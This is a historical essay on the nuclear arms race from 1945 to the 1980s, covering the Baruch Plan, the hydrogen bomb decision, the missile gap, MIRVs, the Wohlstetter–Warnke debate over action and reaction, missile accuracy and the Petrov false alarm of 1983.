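As the fear of a German bomb receded, many Manhattan Project scientists began to fear a postwar arms race, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002). In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the refugee physicist James Franck and including Szilard, told the government that secrecy could not protect the American lead for long, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and no country could corner the world's uranium. The committee predicted that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

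Franck's committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use in war. Its members feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. If the prospects for agreement looked poor, they preferred to keep the bomb secret for as long as possible, which would at least delay the race.

A panel of four senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard organised a petition, signed by 70 scientists, asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. The petition did not reach Truman before the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

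The forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. The proposal is more doubtful. Soviet agents were already sending reports from inside Los Alamos, so a demonstration would have told Stalin little new, though it might have changed his view of American intentions.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The American plan for international control began with a report in March 1946 by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The group doubted that inspectors could police nationally run nuclear plants, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run all plants that could make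 bomb material. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. If a country seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would have perhaps a year's warning before it could build a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his negotiator, added automatic punishments for violations to the plan and presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that simply banned the bomb.

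| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Authority runs dangerous plants and can search for secret ones | None specified at first; from 1947, periodic checks on national plants |
| Sanctions | Swift penalties for listed violations | States punish offenders under their own laws |
| Veto | No veto over penalties | Veto stays |
| Who disarms first | Controls come first, in stages, and the United States then gives up its bombs | All bombs destroyed within three months, and controls follow |

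The hardest problem was probably the order of the steps, because a treaty takes time to carry out and one side is more exposed than the other in the meantime. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveys and handed over its uranium while only the United States had bombs, and the surveys would have shown American planners where to aim. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its roughly nine bombs before anyone could check on a Soviet programme that Stalin had made a top priority in August 1945.

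The quarrel over the veto mattered less than the speakers implied. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have stopped it only by war or the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

The United States tested two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the talks. In December the UN commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote settled nothing. The commission's permanent members were still reporting on their consultations in October 1949, after the Soviet test, according to a United Nations record. That autumn a committee of scientists at Brookhaven, a government laboratory, complained that the American delegation was presenting its plan on a "like-it-or-leave-it basis", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949). The committee may have been right about the tactics, but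 it is difficult to imagine Stalin accepting foreign managers in Soviet uranium mines on any terms.

### Why a hydrogen bomb has no natural size limit

A fission bomb explodes when enough uranium or plutonium comes together to sustain a chain reaction. Until the bomb is fired, designers have to keep the material in a shape or arrangement that cannot sustain one, which gets harder as they use more material. The largest pure fission bomb the United States tested, code-named King, yielded 500 kilotons in 1952.

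A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the merging of light nuclei such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion starts only at enormous temperatures, however much deuterium there is. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the AEC, explained that once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could keep adding deuterium, which was cheap, and the energy would rise in proportion. The size of the aircraft would limit a bomb delivered by air, but a bomb delivered by ship would not have that limit.

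In early 1951 the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb. Their design put the fusion fuel in a separate part of the weapon and used radiation from a fission bomb to compress it before the explosion could blow the weapon apart. A small fission explosion could then ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. The first full test, Mike, yielded 10 megatons in November 1952.

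The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Castle Bravo, tested on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much. The area destroyed grows more slowly than the yield, because the radius of blast damage rises roughly with the cube root of the yield. A thousandfold increase in energy therefore gives ten times the radius and a hundred times the area, while a hundredfold increase gives about 22 times the area. The committee's majority had made almost the same estimate in 1949, when it put the increase in area at 20 to 100 times for 100 to 1,000 times the energy.

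Fallout did not follow this rule, and it made Bravo notorious. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee from that spring record a test, evidently Bravo, that yielded 14 megatons instead of the 2 to 8 its designers had expected, and caused very serious fallout problems. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the designers had not properly studied one form of the lithium in the fuel. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

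Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb the same year. No country ever built it, so competition did not drive bombs to the largest size physically possible.

### The decision of January 1950

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, surprised most of the American government. The Navy had expected it in 1965, the Army in 1960 and the Air Force by 1952, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, noted in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most of the atomic scientists had predicted a test four or five years after the end of the war.

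Teller had been pushing for a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, since the early 1940s. He now had powerful allies, including the physicist Ernest Lawrence, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five members. They argued that the Soviet Union would certainly build the weapon in time, and that if the United States held back, it would at best become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering. They saw no moral difference between this bomb and any other weapon. Teller also wrote in 1950 that deciding whether to build it was up to the American people and their representatives, and was not part of a scientist's job.

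The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Nobody present favoured an all-out effort to build the Super. The members supported other work on nuclear weapons, however, and asked for more bomb material, more weapons for battlefield use, and continued work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

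Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", since its only advantage over existing bombs was that it could devastate a vast area. They believed America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union built and used one, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example.

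Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more practical. The United States would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Nobody could be confident that a design worked without exploding it, and other countries would very probably detect a test from a distance. This largely avoided the problem of inspection that had wrecked the Baruch Plan, since neither side would have needed to let in foreign inspectors. If another country cheated, the United States would still have had its atomic bombs.

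Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the weapon but could not conclude that the country should forgo it. Three of the five AEC commissioners opposed a crash programme, while Strauss and the military chiefs supported one. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to advise him, Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When the officials said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

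Four days earlier, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed in London to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990) recounts that he had attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946. The pressure grew once Washington learned the details, and in March Truman ordered a more urgent programme.

Nobody offered the Soviet Union the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. According to an essay on the decision in The New York Review of Books, no representative of either government ever raised the possibility of an alternative with the other. In 1952 another panel under Oppenheimer urged the US government not to carry out the first hydrogen bomb test, but the test went ahead on schedule.

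### Could the United States have waited?

York argued in 1975 that the United States could safely have taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have continued its own program despite American restraint. In his worst plausible case, it would have tested its first multi-megaton bomb at the same time as it actually did. In the case he thought most probable, it would have taken longer, because there would have been no Mike test to show that a better design existed.

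| First test | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Soviet bomb, part fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| American multi-megaton bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet multi-megaton bomb | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

The Soviet bomb of August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, and an aircraft could carry it. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, put its power at 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. But the United States had already tested a slightly larger bomb, King. York supposed that the Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme, which could have used better computers than in 1950 and the results of the boosting experiments. Even if the Soviet Union had finished a few months earlier,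 it would have needed years after a successful test to build a large stockpile. The United States could produce weapons faster and had more than ten times as many.

York may have underestimated how long the Americans would have taken without the Super programme. Teller and Ulam found their design during calculations for a 1951 test called George, which York himself describes as a response to the Soviet bomb. Without the programme, that test might not have taken place. York also had hindsight, while in 1949 nobody in Washington could be sure how far along the Soviet work was.

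Soviet records opened in the 1990s support part of his case. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that intelligence about American research prompted the first Soviet studies in 1945, and that documents from Fuchs led the government to order an investigation in June 1948 into whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. But the leadership put off ordering one built until Truman had announced his decision. Four days later a Soviet committee was discussing how to speed up the work, and the formal order came on 26 February. News of Mike in 1952 led the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, to demand every possible effort. Bravo then convinced Soviet physicists that an efficient design existed, and they found the crucial idea within about two months.

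The Soviet Union would probably still have developed a two-stage bomb without American tests to copy, but later. The physicist Andrei Sakharov designed the 1953 bomb in the autumn of 1948, and by January 1949 he had noted that a separate atomic explosion might compress the fuel. Goncharov dates the search for a practical two-stage design to 1952, before the American Mike test.

Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do, and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have regarded an American decision to hold back as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it.

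Sakharov's judgement is a serious objection to the majority's hope of setting an example, but it hardly weakens York's argument, which already assumed that Stalin would carry on. The two disagree mostly about how much restraint would have gained. York's best outcome was that a few years' delay would have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control. He gave this much less than an even chance but thought it was worth a small risk. Sakharov's judgement is also about Stalin, who died in March 1953. The Soviet government continued its programme after his death and ordered a still bigger bomb eight months later. The United States had such a large lead that it could probably have stopped first without becoming much less safe, but stopping probably would not have prevented the hydrogen bomb.

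### Momentum, secrecy and commitment

Competition explains why the atomic bomb project started, but not why it continued after Strasbourg. By then the official reason was the war with Japan, and the government had committed about $2 billion. Kaplan argues in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* that nobody ever made a separate decision to drop the bomb, and that its use was inevitable once the United States had resolved to build it. The project certainly had a great deal of momentum, but on 10 August 1945, with another bomb almost ready, Truman ordered no more atomic attacks without his express permission.

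Competition affected the hydrogen bomb more directly, and each government reacted within months to what the other did. Some other pressures had little to do with the enemy. In July 1950 the Soviet weapons laboratory considered whether a very large fission bomb would do instead. Its scientific council decided against this, partly because a hydrogen bomb would demonstrate mastery of a new source of energy. Oppenheimer described a similar attraction in 1954, testifying that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He doubted that his committee would have written its report in the same tone if it had known of Teller and Ulam's idea.

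A government's commitment to a design could also slow weapons development. In November 1953 the Soviet government ordered a more powerful version of Sakharov's first design, which he had promised too hastily. The physicists soon saw that it held little promise, but the order kept some of them working on it, and it was July 1955 before the government postponed the test.

Secrecy did a poor job of hiding work on the atomic bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Secrecy did, however, limit the argument over the hydrogen bomb to a small number of officials and scientists. The General Advisory Committee had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement, but Truman made his announcement before that happened.

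Sakharov worked willingly under even tighter secrecy. In a passage quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he recalled that he found the work horrible but felt like a soldier in a scientific war.

Oppenheimer argued against secrecy in July 1953, a month before the Soviet thermonuclear test. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* he described American policy as simply keeping ahead, and guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind. He thought this lead would soon be little comfort, because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. The two powers would be like "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He wanted the government to tell the public roughly how many weapons existed and what they could do, to consult its allies, and to improve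 its defences against attack.

He also denied that the build-up had been inevitable. He wrote that it was technically natural but would not have occurred if Congress had refused the money. That December the government suspended his security clearance, and the charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954 the AEC refused to restore his clearance.

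## Missiles and the dispute over action and reaction, 1955–1991

A government had hours to respond to an attack by bombers. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a warhead from one continent to another, reaches its target in about half an hour. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957, and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States had no successful full-range test until November 1958, and many Americans concluded that they were losing a race.

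### The missile gap

In November 1957 a panel of outside advisers led by Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's nuclear forces on the ground. The fear made some sense. Joseph Alsop, the columnist who coined the phrase "missile gap", recalled in a comment printed with Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* that the American forces made up only about 50 targets and had no system to warn of incoming missiles. With 150 ICBMs, the Soviet Union could have aimed three at each target.

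American agencies disagreed about how fast the danger was growing. A secret memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the forecasts they had made the year before for Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| Forecast made in 1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The highest numbers came from the Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, and the lowest from the services that competed with it for money.

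Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though Air Force intelligence dissented and put it at about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, later wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the 1961 estimate was four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Four is probably the number that analysts had identified, while the official range allowed for others they had missed. The United States was ahead by both Ellsberg's figure and the official range.

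The agencies did, however, credit the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter points out that American officials had underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles by roughly as much as they had overestimated its ICBMs.

Ellsberg concluded from the new figures that Khrushchev had chosen not to run a crash programme in the only years when Soviet missiles might have disarmed the United States, and had been bluffing when he boasted of turning them out "like sausages". At RAND, Ellsberg had worked seventy-hour weeks and turned down the pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect it. In a passage quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, he wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working obsessively against "an illusory threat".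 The intelligence agencies had a less reassuring explanation. They believed the Soviet force was small because the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and Moscow was waiting for a better one.

### Whether the races were mistakes

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, compared the missile gap with the earlier race against a German atomic bomb. They argued that in both cases able, well-meaning experts sprinted against a rival that was not sprinting, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous weapons. Belfield's longer essay, *Are you really in a race?*, suggests that the missile-gap scare advanced American ICBMs by about five years. That is probably an overestimate, because Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The scare mostly affected how many missiles the United States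 bought and how quickly.

Belfield also noticed that learning the truth in 1961 did not stop the build-up. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

Racing can still be right when a country doesn't know what its rival is doing. Alsop compared it to fire insurance, which sensible people buy even though their houses will probably never burn down. He recalled that in October 1960 about 30% of the intelligence community still feared a missile gap, and said that doing nothing was like playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. A commenter on Belfield's essay made a similar point about the atomic bomb, and Belfield agreed that the early decisions in both the atomic and missile races were defensible.

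Alsop's numbers don't establish the risk of a Soviet attack, because a belief held by 30% of analysts does not necessarily have a 30% chance of being true, and a Soviet lead would not have made an attack certain. Suppose the chance of a lead was 30% and the chance that Moscow would then attack was 5%. The risk would be 1.5%, which could still justify a great deal of spending. But a missile build-up, unlike fire insurance, can increase the danger by frightening a rival into building more. Dispersing the bombers and building a warning system would have provided some of the same protection with less risk of provoking that response.

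Another commenter objected that two cases cannot show that governments usually overestimate their rivals, and Belfield replied that he had meant to write a cautionary tale, not a survey. American intelligence services had mostly expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. If governments err in both directions, the best lesson from the missile gap is that it is worth a lot to find out what a rival actually has.

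### McNamara's theory and the claim that technology had escaped control

On 18 September 1967, McNamara gave the best-known account of action and reaction, the theory that each side builds up its weapons in response to what the other has done or is expected to do. He told an audience in San Francisco that planners had to assume the worst plausible case about an enemy. New missiles take years to build, so each side prepares for what the other might have by then, and the other side then plans for the worst in response to those preparations. He admitted that the United States had more warheads than it needed because in 1961 it had planned for a possible Soviet build-up that did not happen.

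McNamara's main example was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor that destroys incoming warheads. In remarks quoted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he said that if the United States built a heavy ABM system, the Soviets would expand their offensive forces to cancel it out. He then announced a light system, supposedly to defend against China. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) calls the speech "deeply conflicted". The Office of the Historian records that McNamara had privately advised President Johnson against deploying the Nike-X defence, even though he expected Congress to "crucify" him for opposing a full system.

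In 1970 two veterans of the Manhattan Project, Herbert York and Ralph Lapp, made a more radical claim. York, a physicist who had defended the advice against a crash hydrogen bomb programme, argued in *Race to Oblivion* that American decisions, often made without regard to Soviet actions, had set the pace for most steps in the race. He blamed eager technologists, contractors and rival military services. As weapons got faster, he expected the power to decide whether a nuclear war had begun to pass from statesmen to junior officers, and eventually to machines. Lapp argued in *Arms Beyond Doubt: The Tyranny of Weapons Technology* that governments were buying weapons because engineers could make them, and finding political reasons afterwards.

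McNamara himself had spoken of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, but the two explanations have different implications. If each side is reacting to the other, mutual restraint should slow both, but if the pressure to build comes from laboratories and contractors at home, a government could face it even without a serious rival.

### Multiple warheads

The cheapest way to defeat a missile defence is to send more warheads than it has interceptors. In 1964 the United States authorised work on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and releases each towards a separate target. (An older arrangement scattered several warheads around a single target, like buckshot.)

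The Soviet defence that justified them hardly existed. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who took the Soviet threat very seriously, recalled in a comment on Wohlstetter's work that American officials had at one time expected about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, recounted the alarms in The New York Review of Books in 1979. Work near Leningrad looked like a missile defence until the Soviet Union abandoned it. A system around Moscow came next, but construction slowed in 1967. Then the Pentagon worried about the Tallinn system, a network spread across much of the country, which the CIA gradually concluded was meant to shoot down aircraft. Soviet leaders encouraged these fears, as when Khrushchev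 told reporters in 1961 that his interceptors could "hit a fly in outer space".

Nitze thought the estimates had been reasonable. The Soviet Union had tested one system, Griffon, against both aircraft and missiles, and by his account gave up the missile role because Griffon would not work against MIRVs. If so, the theory of action and reaction explains this case quite well, except that the United States kept its MIRVs after the Soviet Union gave up that role.

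In 1972 the ABM Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, later cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. This removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States had been installing them on Minuteman III missiles since June 1970. Kistiakowsky writes that one government agency had proposed a moratorium on testing in 1969, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly rejected it. In 1970 the United States offered a ban with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but still allow tests, which would have let it catch up. A ban would have been hard to verify once both sides had tested MIRVs, because satellites could show how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried.

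In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, suggested to senators that MIRVs could also be used to attack Soviet missiles in their silos. According to Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, the Senate approved the 1972 agreements only in exchange for an extensive programme of new American weapons. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said that year that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully.

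The main consequence was a stronger incentive to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Aiming two warheads at each silo raises the chance to 96%.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 (one warhead per silo) | 667 (two warheads per silo) |
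| Attacker's remaining warheads | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Victim's surviving warheads | 200 | 120 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up all its missiles and still faces 200 warheads. If each carries three, it destroys nearly all of the enemy's missiles and keeps a third of its own. Each government knows the other can make the same calculation, so in a crisis both may be afraid to wait.

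By the late 1970s American analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. Kistiakowsky gave several reasons to doubt that anyone would try. Silos held fewer than a quarter of America's strategic warheads, and most of the rest were on submarines and bombers. The first explosions would throw up debris that could destroy warheads arriving later. A president might also launch the missiles before the attack reached them. Relying on such a launch is safe only if the warning system never gives a false alarm.

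### Wohlstetter's rebuttal

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had spent years at RAND studying how to protect bombers from surprise attack, used newly declassified figures to argue against the idea of a spiral. He took long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber forces from the defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. He excluded short-term forecasts that dealt mainly with launchers already under construction, leaving 51 predictions made between 1962 and 1971.

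| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Soviet force exceeded the middle of the range | Soviet force exceeded the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 42 |

On average, the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs as the middle forecasts had predicted. Wohlstetter thought that forecasters had overcorrected because they were embarrassed by the overestimates behind the missile gap. The forecasters also assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to destroy a few American cities, as many American strategists thought it should.

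He also denied that an exaggerated threat has to produce a build-up. McNamara rejected a heavy defence of American cities because he expected the Soviet force to be too large to stop. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because it underestimated how soon missiles would get past them.

Wohlstetter's second article argued that the United States had not been racing. In 1974 dollars, the US budget for strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in the peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of US strategic warheads had peaked at two and a half times the 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads grew by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, but their average yield fell by a factor of four and a half.

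He combined these two trends using equivalent megatonnage, which raises each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so the area destroyed grows with the square of that cube root. A rough calculation from his averages gives 1.5 ÷ 4.5^(2/3), or about 0.55, so the area that American warheads could devastate had fallen by nearly half.

Wohlstetter argued that so many people had missed this because they noticed new weapons arriving and ignored old ones leaving. The United States had retired nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers and their reconnaissance versions, along with more than six-sevenths of the aircraft and missiles it had used for air defence in 1959. He also disputed the idea that whatever can be built must be built, listing weapons that the government had cancelled after spending heavily on them, including a nuclear-powered aircraft,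 the B-70 bomber and the Skybolt missile. He thought new technology had often made war less likely. Missiles in submarines and hardened silos could survive an attack, so nobody had to fire them in a hurry, and electronic locks prevented local crews from arming weapons without permission.

### How well the rebuttal holds up

Wohlstetter's count overstates his evidence because most of the 51 predictions are repeated forecasts of the same few forces. If a forecaster misjudges one Soviet build-up in 1965 and again in 1966, the two errors are not independent tests. The period also suits his argument, since it begins just after the missile gap and ends before the Soviet Union had deployed any MIRVs.

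Wohlstetter's budget figures start near a peak. He acknowledged that strategic spending was low in the late 1940s and climbed steeply after the Korean War began. A longer series would therefore show a rise, a plateau and a fall, which is still not an endless spiral. But the figures cover only American spending, and Soviet spending rose steadily throughout, so they cannot show whether the two arsenals together were becoming less destructive.

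Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, objected that he had counted the wrong things. American governments had justified MIRVs and missile defences by predicting Soviet missile defences, Soviet MIRVs and Chinese ICBMs, all of which arrived late or never. In his 1967 report, McNamara had raised the possibility of a long-range Chinese missile test that year, but none took place until 1973. Halperin and Stone added that officials could make a small threat look large by choosing which secrets to release, regardless of what was in the classified estimates. Theirs is the best of the objections, and Nitze's figures for the missing Soviet interceptors support it, although he was a critic of the arms controllers.

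Kistiakowsky went too far the other way when he described twenty years of consistent exaggeration, since he conceded that American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet ICBM programme of the late 1960s. A CIA history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, attributes the underestimate to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

After the period Wohlstetter studied, American errors shifted from underestimating Soviet missile forces to overestimating them. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked American estimates of the 1970s and 1980s against the papers of a senior Soviet official. In 1981–82 American agencies projected about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, assuming that Moscow would ignore the limits in the unratified SALT II treaty. Soviet planners had aimed for 6,200 to 6,500. The agencies also thought that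 Soviet missiles were much more accurate than they were. In the early 1980s they credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy American silos that, by Podvig's calculation, it only barely achieved in 1991.

He concludes that the inertia of the Soviet Union's own arms industry mainly drove its build-up. The government chose three different MIRVed missiles at once largely to satisfy the bureaus that had designed them and to save on converting silos. York and Lapp had described this kind of pressure, though mainly in the United States.

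Paul C. Warnke, another former Pentagon official, did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures. In his 1975 article "Apes on a Treadmill", he argued that neither side could do anything useful with nuclear superiority. He wanted the United States to suspend many of its new programmes and see whether Moscow responded. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote his remark approvingly and say they found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever reciprocated American restraint. They rely a good deal on interviews with former officials, several of whom had worked on the policies in dispute. It is also unclear how much restraint there had been. By Kistiakowsky's figures, America's strategic warheads more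 than doubled between 1970 and 1979, even though its missile launchers hardly increased.

A Pentagon history completed in 1981, which Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no general law, which seems right. A 1995 study for the Pentagon found that the Soviet Union responded to qualitative advances in American technology, but that domestic pressures mostly determined how many weapons it built. On this evidence, the theory of action and reaction is better at explaining which weapons states invent than how many they buy.

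### Smaller bombs and better aim

On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. *Are you really in a race?* treats the test as an immediate response to a speech on 21 October, in which Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, signalled that Washington knew there was no missile gap. But Khrushchev had already announced the test on 17 October. The bomb was too heavy to be a practical weapon, and neither side followed it with anything larger. The total yield of the American stockpile had peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960, and by 1994, after the Cold War reductions, it was about 2,400.

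Better aim made much of this decline possible. In the mid-1950s the American ICBM programme accepted typical errors of three to five nautical miles, which made a very large bomb necessary and a city the obvious target. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. If *r* is the distance at which an explosion will destroy a silo, the chance that one reliable warhead destroys it is approximately

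P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²).

When *r* equals the CEP, the chance is 50%. Doubling *r* raises it to 94%, but *r* grows only with the cube root of the yield, so this takes a bomb eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP has the same effect with no extra yield. For a constant chance of success, the yield needed therefore falls with the cube of the error:

new yield ÷ old yield ≈ (new CEP ÷ old CEP)³.

Podvig's figures for the largest Soviet ICBM, the R-36M, show how much this matters. The first version with MIRVs had a CEP of about 700 metres and its successor about 370 metres. The ratio cubed is 0.15, so a warhead of 0.15 megatons on the newer missile would have threatened a silo about as much as one megaton on the older one. The Soviet Union kept warheads of half a megaton and took the improvement as a better chance of destroying its targets. (The rule is only approximate, and breaks down when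 a warhead lands so close that the silo is inside the crater.)

The R-36M could carry either one warhead of 20 megatons or ten of 0.4 megatons. The ten had a fifth of the single warhead's explosive energy, but they could devastate almost three-quarters of the area and strike ten separate targets. A government that replaces the single warhead with the ten therefore reduces its total megatonnage but increases the danger to the other side's silos.

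### Why missiles became accurate

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the people who designed missile guidance systems for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), and found that missiles became more accurate because institutions pushed for it, not because engineering progress made it inevitable. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT was committed to building ever more precise gyroscopes and worked hard to persuade the armed services that they needed them. The Air Force wanted to hit Soviet military targets and paid for precision. The Navy designed its first submarine missile, Polaris, to retaliate against cities, and for years asked for less accuracy. Airlines used similar guidance technology, but once it was accurate enough to guide a plane to an airport, their suppliers competed on reliability and cost.

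The Soviet record is consistent with this. Podvig reports that in the late 1970s Soviet designers were developing a warhead that could steer itself to the target, but that the government did not put it on any missiles it deployed in those years.

MacKenzie's findings weaken Lapp's claim that technology had become a tyrant, since organisations directed its development. But they offer less reassurance about political control, because those organisations had their own reasons for wanting accuracy, and a president who wanted to stop pursuing it would have had to overrule them.

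### The alarm of September 1983

York's fear about junior officers and machines nearly came true on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one Minuteman missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow that received the signal. Relations between the two countries were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

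Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered full service only the year before, and ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

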